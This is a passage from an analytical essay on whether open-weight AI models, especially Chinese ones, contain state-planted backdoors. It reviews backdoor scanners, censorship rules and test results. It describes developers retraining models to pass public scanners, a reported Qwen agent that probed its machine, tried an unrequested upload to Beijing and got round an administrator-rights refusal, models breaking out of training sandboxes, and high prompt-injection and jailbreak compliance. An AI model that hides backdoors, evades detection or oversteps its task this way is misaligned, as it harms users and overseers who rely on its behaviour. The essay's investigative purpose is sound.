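These results don't contradict Microsoft's. None of the methods that Hughes and colleagues describe in detail starts from leaked training text, and Microsoft counts its scanner as successful if it finds any string that changes the model's behaviour enough. In one of the five successes on insecure code, the string did not resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a loose variant of the trigger, but given the benchmark results, the scanner may instead have found an unrelated weakness. The difference may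 not matter much to a customer deciding whether to use the model, but it matters a great deal to anyone accusing the developer of planting a backdoor.

### BAIT, TrojAI and internal probes

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. A seven-token payload from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3.4 × 10^31 possibilities, far too many to check one at a time. But a model that has learned to produce one fixed sentence tends to complete it once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary, as a possible first word, to the end of a set of ordinary prompts and follows the most likely continuations. If the same continuation has an average probability above 0.9 across the prompts, BAIT reports a backdoor.

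Shen and colleagues ran BAIT on 153 models and reported a mean ROC-AUC of 0.98. ROC-AUC is the probability that the scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Five older methods averaged about 0.61. BAIT also separated clean from backdoored models perfectly in a small test that included models with 70 billion weights. It works through a closed API if the provider reveals the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and it detected backdoors in three OpenAI models that the researchers had fine-tuned.

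BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on some of their own models, with detection rates between 43% and 92% depending on the model family. It often ranked some other string above the real payload, and on one family it did not finish within 24 hours. They were comparing it with their own scanner, so an independent test would carry more weight. BAIT's main limitation is that it depends on a payload that stays nearly the same, so a backdoor that wrote a different subtle bug into each program would give it no fixed sentence to complete.

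The US government has paid for research of this kind since 2019. IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, planned its TrojAI programme for two years and then extended it, eventually to language models (IARPA, *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*). Researchers made large sets of models, some clean and some backdoored, and challenged outside teams to tell them apart (Resilience Media, 2026). For one round, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology fine-tuned copies of Meta's Llama 2 and poisoned a known percentage of them, according to its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. BAIT came first in that round with a perfect score, though on only 12 models.

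The programme produced two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in the numbers that make up the model, and trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected payload to an input that would cause it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which completed the agency's account in January 2026, still listed unsolved problems after about six years of work.

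Other researchers use probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers while it runs. Anthropic found in 2024 that simple probes could detect when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues located the parts of a model responsible for a backdoor. Disabling about 3% of the model's attention heads, components that each do part of the attention calculation, cut the backdoor's success rate by over 90%. The researchers could also switch the payload on without the trigger, or suppress it when the trigger was present, by adjusting the model's internal numbers at a single point.

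These tools are powerful for someone who has already seen a backdoor work. They are much less useful for finding one, because a probe can't detect a payload until a prompt activates it. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect testers to have such prompts.

### When the planter is the original developer

If the developer planted the backdoor before the model's first release, investigators can't compare the model with a clean original, as they could with BadSeek. Comparing it with an earlier model from the same developer doesn't help much, because nearly every weight will differ for legitimate reasons.

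Less direct comparisons become harder too. Hughes and colleagues noticed that their backdoored models were odd partly because scores on a truthfulness test shifted by between −7.5 and +10 points, but they measured this against models fine-tuned on clean data. TrojAI entrants could practise on models that the organisers had labelled as clean or poisoned, but no such set exists for a company's new flagship model.

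Full control of training also gives a developer more choice about how and when to plant the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues doubt that any model poisoned by quick, cheap fine-tuning would enter production, because the side effects are too obvious. A developer could spend months planting the backdoor, measure the side effects and delete the poisoned examples afterwards.

Backdoors can be designed to resist detection, and the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues includes one that was. But evading detection can damage the model. When Shen and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew how BAIT worked, the backdoor evaded detection only after heavy poisoning. The model's score on ordinary tasks fell to 67% of its original value, and the payload appeared in responses to 9% of prompts without the trigger. No reputable company could release a model like that. However, this was one attempt by the scanner's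 own inventors, and a large developer would have the resources to make many more.

A developer's greatest advantage is probably that it knows the published scanners. Microsoft's scanner detected 88% of the fixed-phrase backdoors, but nobody had used it beforehand to discard the models it caught. A developer could do that and keep retraining until its model passed every public test, so a clean scan of an official release is weaker evidence than the published detection rates imply.

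A developer can't test a backdoor against scanners that don't exist yet, and anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can scan it again years later. For example, a company that hid a fixed-phrase backdoor in an open-weight model in early 2024 would have had to hope it could withstand both BAIT and Microsoft's scanner, neither of which was public then. I think this is a real deterrent for any company that expects to be in business in ten years, though a later scan doesn't protect anyone in the meantime.

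### Proving who planted it

If a scanner found a string that made a well-known company's official release write insecure code, investigators would first have to show that somebody had planted the behaviour, since ordinary models also respond badly to strings that nobody chose. Evidence of design would help, such as a payload that sends data to a specific address, or a long and unlikely trigger that works almost every time while similar strings do nothing.

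Investigators who found a backdoor would then have to identify who planted it, and the backdoor itself reveals little about that. A scanner recovers a trigger and perhaps a payload, and these could look the same whether the company's leadership, a rogue employee or an outsider was responsible. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a user could include poisoned data by mistake. The "backdoor attribution" method of Yu and colleagues traces a backdoor to components inside the model, not to a person or an organisation.

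Outsiders can rule out some suspects. They can compare a suspicious file with the developer's official release to check whether someone altered and republished the weights. If the developer has published the base model and it lacks the backdoor, somebody probably planted the backdoor during later training. If public web pages contain the trigger next to the payload, data poisoning by an outsider becomes more likely.

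None of these clues is conclusive. A developer could put poisoned pages on the web as cover, and a hostile intelligence service could choose a payload that appears to benefit another country. Even the signature-based backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe would prove only that whoever activated it had the secret key.

The best evidence would be the training data, the versions of the model saved during training, and the logs showing who changed what, all of which belong to the developer. If a rogue employee or an intruder was responsible, the company would have good reason to search those records and publish what it found. But leadership could destroy the records if it was responsible, so proof would depend on a whistleblower, a leak, or investigators with the legal power to seize them before that happened.

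## Political controls that Chinese rules put into models

Chinese political censorship is the clearest documented case of a state shaping what developers train into their models. The government published the order, so its source is known.

### What the rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bars content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability.

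The Measures cover services offered to the public in China, and Article 2 exempts organisations that don't offer any. Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Pan and Xu go further than the text when they write, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, that every Chinese model needs government approval before release. A developer that published weights only for foreigners would apparently fall outside the rules. But the large developers also serve Chinese users and probably have little reason to train a separate, uncensored model for export.

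Companies must do much of the testing of their services themselves. They must also make sure that their training data is lawful, and prevent illegal content by screening outputs and retraining models. Because retraining changes the weights, the rules affect the model itself, which a website filter would not. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, handles registration and can fine companies or shut them down. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of specialised CAC teams auditing how models answered politically sensitive questions. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

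Technical standards set out the details. An early one named more than 30 risks. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* notes that many, such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, would be familiar anywhere, but that the standard also has guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history. A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect that November. Tech Jack Solutions lists its main thresholds as at least 2,000 test questions, a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, and a 5% limit on contaminated training data. The standard is formally a recommendation, although CEIAS describes the keyword library as compulsory. The keyword lists are secret, but CEIAS expects them to include the names of top leaders, Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan.

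### What the weights contain

A chatbot's refusal to answer a question may come from the model or from a filter around it. Pan and Xu found that Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes told users to change the subject and then erased the conversation. This behavior comes from software around the model. Researchers have to run the downloaded weights themselves to measure what training put into the model.

CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, ran such a test on DeepSeek V4 Flash in July 2026. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, describes it in the post *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one about somewhere else. One pair matched the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to mass famine in China, with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. An online service that gives access to many models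 blocked some of the prompts, so CTGT ran the model on its own machines.

Four AI models from American companies scored how fully each answer dealt with the facts, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 human scores. The avoidance score is 100 minus that score. According to Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, DeepSeek's model averaged 71.21 for avoidance on the core set of Chinese political questions and 25.76 on the matched controls, a gap of 45.45 points. The gap for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was 0.43. No DeepSeek server was involved, so only the weights can explain a difference as large as DeepSeek's.

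Chinese developers other than DeepSeek also release weights that contain these controls. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge* found heavy censorship in open-weight models from three Chinese developers: DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5. The models sometimes gave correct answers to questions they usually answered falsely, so training had suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. They answered truthfully much more often when given plain text to continue instead of a chat question, or when shown a few examples first. Both techniques leave the weights unchanged, and some false answers remained with each.

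False answers are harder to notice than refusals. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt this. But the model may simply have lacked the correct information, since American models also gave some completely wrong answers.

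### How often models refuse

The larger studies reached most models through the developers' own services, so their refusal rates can include refusals caused by the services' filters rather than the models. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations where possible. Asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models' refusal rates ranged from 0% to 2.8%.

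Censored Chinese training text could explain some of the gap between Chinese and American models, but if it were the main cause, refusals should depend mainly on the language of the question. Every model refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that general weakness in the Chinese models was not the main cause either. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was based on a version released before the Measures took effect. This fits the theory that the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM also had a university background, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved causation.

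In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a more controlled design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the city names and the word for the government between versions, so any difference in refusals must come from the place. The table gives the percentage of English requests that each group of models refused.

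| Models | Set in China | Set in another country | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, drew up a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the cities were Chinese.

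The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion. They refused 23.6% of requests to express support for the government and 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of it. They refused 41.7% of requests to criticise the government and 65.7% of requests to mobilise people against it. Political scientists have found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerate a good deal of complaint but remove posts that could mobilise people.

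In Chinese, the effect of setting a request in China fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. The models deflected more often instead, pointing users to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. These deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so a test that counts only outright refusals would miss many of them.

Refusals are rare in ordinary commercial work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) recorded 18 refusals in 23,736 answers from eight Chinese models, and none from the other models. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 refused nothing when accessed through an intermediary, but the researchers caution that this doesn't show what Moonshot's own service would do.

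### Western models have some of the same habits

In Liu and colleagues' test, the American models refused 22.9% of requests set in China but almost none set elsewhere. No Chinese regulator controls those models' developers, so a pattern of refusals isn't enough to show that a state ordered the refusals.

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, found a similar pattern when it tested ten models, including at least one from DeepSeek. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% of those about freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but produced all five about Donald Trump. Meta's open-weight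 Llama 4 Maverick did the same, and in one refusal it mentioned that criticising leaders may be illegal in China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so developers can evidently avoid the problem.

The official line can also enter a model through training data that nobody chose for political reasons. In a *Nature* study described by Osmonbekov, researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. Its answers were then friendlier to Beijing than the original model's almost 80% of the time. They also asked commercial models the same political questions in two languages, and judged Claude Opus's Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English one in 88.2% of cases. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, likewise warn that training on state-censored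 text pulls a model's answers towards the state's position.

Comparing a model's answers in two languages can also miss a bias that appears in both. *Model Audit* found only a small difference between DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese and English answers about China, because the English ones were already strongly favourable. It ranked V4 Pro the most pro-China model in both languages.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) also found very high refusal rates in two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, for questions about political figures when prompted in Russian. Some of these refusals may reflect gaps in knowledge, because the study also counted replies that the model had no information about the person.

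### Distilling around the controls, and removing them

CTGT's main experiment tested whether censorship spreads when an American model learns from a Chinese one. CTGT trained GPT-OSS-120B with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. It did not alter DeepSeek's weights, although the headline of Albergotti's (2026) report on the experiment, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, suggests that CTGT removed the controls.

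Whenever the student model got a finance problem wrong, the system found the first faulty step and inserted a short hint written by DeepSeek's model. The student continued from there, and training covered only about the next 100 tokens. For comparison, CTGT trained a second student on hints that GPT-OSS had written for itself.

Neither student became noticeably more evasive about China. Penligent gives a gap of −1.39 points for the student that DeepSeek taught and +0.26 for the one that taught itself, compared with +0.43 for the original GPT-OSS. Gorlla claims that every student stayed within one point of the original, which doesn't quite match Penligent's figures, but either difference is tiny compared with the teacher's gap of 45.45 points.

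The result is less reassuring than the headline. None of the training problems concerned anything politically sensitive in China, and several readers of Gorlla's post called the outcome obvious. He replied that CTGT had expected it but thought it worth measuring. CTGT had some reason to check, because earlier research had shown that a model can pick up its teacher's preferences from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. But this happened mainly between models from the same family, and CTGT tested only one pair, from different families. It plans to try a Chinese teacher with a Qwen student next. The teacher also had little influence, since it supplied only short hints and the student that taught itself did about as well at finance.

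Most importantly, a company that fine-tunes a Chinese model starts with that model's weights, including whatever its developer trained into them, whereas CTGT's student model started with OpenAI's weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Qwen derivatives or Cursor's Kimi-based Composer are free of behaviour inherited from the Chinese models. CTGT also didn't test whether security-related behaviour carries over.

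Others have tried to remove the controls. In July 2026, Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) announced that the company had removed the weights responsible for political restrictions in two Chinese models without harming their other abilities. That is a vendor's description of its own product, and an earlier case gives reason for caution. Perplexity, an American AI search company, had fine-tuned a DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion weights to remove its censorship, and a fixed set of test questions found none left. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) then used a program that searches for new topics a model will refuse, and found many remaining refusals that matched Communist Party censorship.

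Perplexity's test missed a good deal, even though the company knew what kind of behaviour it was looking for and who had wanted it in the model. Someone trying to remove a secret backdoor would not know either of those things.

### From public censorship to a secret backdoor

The censorship shows that Chinese developers will change their models on the state's instructions and release the changed weights worldwide. This is evidence that a commercial developer would let a government interfere with its main product. The controls also depend on context in a way that resembles a trigger. For example, changing the city name in a request can make Kimi refuse instead of help.

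These controls are openly imposed bias rather than a backdoor, because Beijing published the rules and anyone with a list of sensitive topics can observe the results. A control would count as a backdoor if it had undisclosed effects outside politics, such as making the model write insecure code after a politically sensitive prompt.

A simple product shows how far the evidence goes. The probability that a model contains a working backdoor ordered by a state is:

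- P(backdoor) = P(order) × P(compliance | order) × P(success | compliance)

The censorship is mostly evidence about the middle term, the chance of compliance. Raising that estimate from 50% to 95% multiplies the product by 1.9. Estimates of the first term could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, and the censorship has little bearing on it. Every registered Chinese service has to follow the content rules, so companies would censor their models whether or not they had a secret backdoor.

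Even 95% may be too high for a secret order. A company that follows a public rule does what its domestic competitors must also do, and it can cite the law to foreign customers. It would have no such excuse if customers discovered that it had sabotaged their software. Whether China's National Intelligence Law, or its equivalents elsewhere, would let officials compel a company anyway is a separate legal question.

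## Suspicious behaviour found in released models

Testers have found two Chinese open-weight models behaving as if they had backdoors. DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned Tibet, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. Both findings rank at Level B on Matsuoka's scale, because the models were official releases and nobody has established malicious intent. The details of both cases fit an accident of training better than a deliberate backdoor.

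A strange result is evidence of a backdoor only if a backdoor would make that result more likely. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

- LR = P(result | the developer planted a backdoor) / P(result | the developer planted nothing)

The new odds of a backdoor are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio (LR). An alarming result can be about equally likely with or without a backdoor, in which case the LR is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

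### DeepSeek-R1's code for Tibet and the Uyghurs

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words make DeepSeek-R1 write worse code. It ran the full 671-billion-parameter model instead of using DeepSeek's app or API, so no filter outside the model can explain the results.

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. In the system prompt, it told the model it was a coding assistant and usually said who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike sent each task five times with each of 121 versions of this prompt, which produced 30,250 responses per model. Another AI model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human scored 85 of the responses as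 a check, and the AI judge was right about which code was vulnerable 91% of the time.

When prompts contained no sensitive words, 19% of the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote was vulnerable. When the code was requested for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate.

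The evidence for the 27.2% figure is fairly weak. Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable responses, compared with 47 or 48 at the normal rate. If the normal rate also comes from 250 responses, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. With 120 versions compared against the plain prompt, three or four could differ this much even if the wording had no effect. Chance probably isn't the whole explanation, because CrowdStrike found significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. A smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed even stronger effects. But CrowdStrike doesn't publish the rate for each version or say whether it corrected for making so many comparisons.

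In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group, in a prompt containing several of the sensitive terms. The model built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but never added a check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and read the users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request an unreported number of times and found severe flaws in every version. In 35% of them, the model stored passwords insecurely. A request for a football fan club's website produced some much milder flaws.

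DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. In some of these cases it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, and then answered only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", but it is the same kind of trained-in refusal that other researchers have found on political questions.

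CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the insecure code, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to produce it. Its preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. In the best-known experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it became hostile in unrelated conversations. CrowdStrike suggests that something like the reverse happened with R1. Training on the Communist Party's positions may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and so made its code for those groups worse.

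That is plausible but untested. Someone could test it by training a model without political controls only to refuse or deflect questions about these groups, and then measuring the quality of its code. A simpler possibility is that R1 is close to refusing whenever these groups come up, and writes careless code when it does comply.

A deliberate backdoor would probably look different in several ways:

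- It would work more reliably, as several of the laboratory backdoors did. An attacker who wanted to enter one organisation's system could do little with eight extra flaws in every hundred programs.
- It would insert a flaw that the attacker knew how to find and use. DeepSeek-R1 made a variety of mistakes that inexperienced programmers also make, such as writing secret values directly into the code. In one example, the code for a financial institution in Tibet wasn't even valid PHP, the language it was meant to be in, and nobody can break into a program that doesn't run.
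- It would not refuse the target's requests. Each refusal to Falun Gong is a lost chance to sabotage Falun Gong's software.

The targets are ambiguous as evidence of a deliberate backdoor. Chinese intelligence has obvious reasons to want access to Uyghur and Falun Gong organisations abroad. But Tibet is under Chinese control, so a backdoor that weakened industrial control systems there would mostly endanger China's own infrastructure. CrowdStrike's list also included government organisations and named American companies, which a foreign spy would presumably value more. CrowdStrike reports no rise in vulnerable code for them.

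Someone planting a backdoor might choose a weak effect because it is easy to deny, and could still exploit it by scanning thousands of websites for mistakes. The study can't rule this out. It would help to know the rate of mistakes in code written for the Islamic State, which was also on CrowdStrike's list, but CrowdStrike doesn't give that figure. If mentioning that group also makes R1's code worse, the model is probably reacting to any group it has learned to treat as objectionable, rather than to Beijing's enemies in particular.

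Customers get the same insecure code whatever the cause. CrowdStrike recommends that companies test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks won't include the companies' own names, locations and clients.

### Qwen's attempted upload to Beijing

Cohere's October 2026 finding is closer to what people usually fear from Chinese models, because the model tried to contact a server in China. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes the incident in detail.

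Cohere was running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model that Alibaba had released in August, on a Microsoft benchmark that measures how well agents handle security analysis. The model had to produce a rule for spotting harmful downloads. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it would not use any tools. It then did the following:

1. It listed the files in a temporary folder.
2. It checked which programs for transferring files the machine had.
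3. It read the settings that the machine uses to look up internet addresses.
4. It tried to upload a short test string to a storage area on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing.
5. It checked whether the upload had worked.

The upload failed because Cohere ran the test in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no internet connection. Cohere warns that the request would have reached the server from a programmer's laptop with normal network access.

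According to Cohere, the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions, and when it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. At that rate, a service that handles ten million agent actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts weekly. The rate is uncertain because press accounts describe only one upload attempt. If Cohere saw only one, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times it. At one in 100,000, a tester would need to run about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

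Cohere tried a shortcut to find the cause, giving the model the beginning of the command from the original incident and letting it write the rest hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of cases, the model filled in 169.254.169.254, an address from which machines on the large American cloud services fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to steal those keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share naming a server on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common of these servers was an Alibaba file service.

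Critics objected that this steers the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurs, as The Indian Express reported. The objection is right about the percentages. The chance of a suspicious network request is a product of two terms:

- P(suspicious request) = P(model starts such a command) × P(suspicious address | it has started one)

Cohere's experiment supplied the start of the command, so it measured only how the model would finish it. A model that has read millions of commands will complete one with an address it has often seen, and the address for access keys is common in public tutorials and security guides. This doesn't explain the original upload, though, because Cohere says the model began that one without help.

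The critics say Alibaba trained the model in thousands of practice environments, where it was rewarded for completing tasks. If those environments regularly stored files on Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default, which would explain the upload. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training another Qwen model in roughly this way, on a large number of coding tasks, each paired with an environment where the model could run its code and learn from the result. That makes the explanation credible, but it doesn't show that any of those tasks used the storage area in Beijing.

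Ivan Zhang, one of Cohere's founders, gave the critics some support, saying that Cohere's own models also learn to cheat on their training tasks and sometimes try creative ways of breaking out of their sandboxes. In a separate offline test, the Qwen model tried an action that required administrator rights and, when the system refused, used a Linux trick to get round the refusal. One would expect this from a model that has been rewarded for finishing tasks despite obstacles, although it looks sinister in a log.

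The table compares the two explanations.

| What Cohere saw | If Alibaba planted it | If it is a leftover from training |
|---|---|---|
| The file contained only a test string | Possible as a check that the route is open, but it steals nothing | Likely, since practice tasks often use dummy data |
| The destination was Alibaba Cloud in Beijing | Possible, but a careless choice that points straight to the culprit | Likely if the practice environments used Alibaba's cloud |
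| The same prompt usually produced normal work | Possible if the backdoor activates at random, but not if the prompt was the trigger | Likely, since rare habits appear unpredictably |
| The model wrote that it would use no tools, then used them | Fits an attempt to hide the action | Also possible, since a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it does |
| In later tests it completed commands with many addresses | Unnecessary, since a working backdoor needs only one real address | Likely if the model is guessing from memory |

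The destination, a server in Beijing, is the most suspicious detail. But a Chinese model trained on Chinese computers could easily use such a server without anyone planning it, though an American model with the same fault would be unlikely to. A likelihood ratio close to 1 therefore seems reasonable, so the finding shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of whether Alibaba plants backdoors.

Cohere takes no position on whether the behaviour was deliberate, but it has a commercial interest in the answer. CNA noted that Cohere sells its models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a customer can run without depending on a foreign power, and competes with free Qwen models for the same customers. BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source* reports that Cohere now also gives away a leading model of its own. This commercial interest is a reason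 to check Cohere's work. After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere made checking easier by publishing the raw records of its tests on Hugging Face, along with a script for reproducing the behaviour.

An initially sceptical reviewer examined Cohere's records but did not independently repeat the test. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, the reviewer found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intentions. Alibaba was not available for comment when the story broke, and coverage in the following days included no reply from it.

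Alibaba could do more than anyone else to settle the matter. It could search its training environments for the storage area's address and publish what it finds, and its cloud business could find out whether the storage area exists and who rents it. The address alone doesn't show that Alibaba would have received the file, because Alibaba Cloud sells storage to the public.

Running a model on customers' own machines keeps their data in-house only if those machines block connections the model doesn't need. Cohere's sandbox blocked such connections, and it would have stopped a deliberate upload as well as an accidental one.

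### Models that anyone can hijack

People sometimes also cite the fact that Chinese models are easy to attack as evidence of backdoors. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. In one test, CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material agents were working on, as an attacker might do by emailing an agent. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

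These weaknesses are serious, but they most likely arose because DeepSeek put less effort into safety training than its American competitors did. A backdoor would look different, because it is valuable only when nobody but its planter knows how to activate it, whereas any criminal who can send an email could exploit an agent this easy to trick.

A developer could in theory deliberately leave a model easy to hijack, so that its government could attack users and blame carelessness. CAISI's results can't distinguish this from real carelessness, and a state could exploit the weakness in either case. Hostile intelligence services can therefore get some of what they would want from a backdoor without the developer's cooperation, which makes planting one less necessary.

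### The US order against DeepSeek

A week before Cohere's announcement, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order removing DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies' computer systems. The order could be important evidence, since a government may know things the public doesn't, but its stated reasons contain very little about the model's weights.

Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, signed the order on 24 July 2026 with immediate effect, but DHS did not make it public until 19 October, MeriTalk reported. The order also bars agencies from buying DeepSeek products. It covers both DeepSeek's own products and those that other companies have built on its models. It does not apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or national security systems, for which other officials are responsible.

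IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) gives data security concerns as the grounds for the order. DeepSeek collects personal information when people create accounts, and it may track their devices. Whatever they type into its apps can end up on servers in China, where the law gives the government extensive access to companies' systems. DHS worries that Chinese intelligence could combine this information with public data to learn about American officials and programmes. These concerns are about the service DeepSeek runs, not the model's weights.

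One sentence in the order does state that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", in the wording that Business Standard's *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026) took from Reuters. According to IBTimes UK, the research that DHS cites for this found several critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. An app is ordinary software that sends messages to a model and displays the replies, so either can be insecure without the other. The research therefore supports a ban on the app, but it is almost no evidence about whether the model's weights contain a backdoor.

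The order can still be reasonable. DHS acted under a 2018 law that lets the government exclude technology because of supply-chain risks, so it didn't need to show that DeepSeek had sabotaged anything. A department that can easily buy something else may sensibly refuse a product on a small suspicion. The order therefore doesn't prove that the suspicion is correct, and neither do the earlier bans by the Commerce Department, the Navy and several states, unless those bodies had separate evidence about the weights.

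The US government may also have evidence that it kept secret. That would be hard to rule out for any country's models, but a public order against a Chinese company would have been a good occasion to reveal at least that such evidence exists. Based on the published reasons, the claim about malware in the models is only an assertion, which is Level D on Matsuoka's scale.

### What the lack of a confirmed case is worth

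In July 2026, Albergotti wrote that nobody had ever produced solid evidence for the fear of hidden backdoors in Chinese models. The two main developments since then have not changed that. The removal order cites no backdoor, and IBTimes UK reported after Cohere's announcement that independent reviewers had found no sign of a deliberate one. Coverage of the argument over Qwen mentions no confirmed case from any country, though one would have been an obvious precedent.

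How reassuring this is depends on how likely it is that a backdoor would have come to light. Let *p* be the probability that a particular developer has planted a backdoor, as estimated before anyone looked. Let *d* be the probability that the searches so far would have led to public confirmation if there was one. Assuming that investigators never confirm a backdoor that isn't there, the probability after they have confirmed nothing is:

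- P(backdoor | nothing confirmed) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* is 5%. If the searches would have caught 10% of backdoors, the result is 0.045 / 0.995, or about 4.5%. If they would have caught 80%, it is 0.01 / 0.96, or about 1%. A clean record therefore cuts the risk by only about a tenth in the first case, but by about four fifths in the second.

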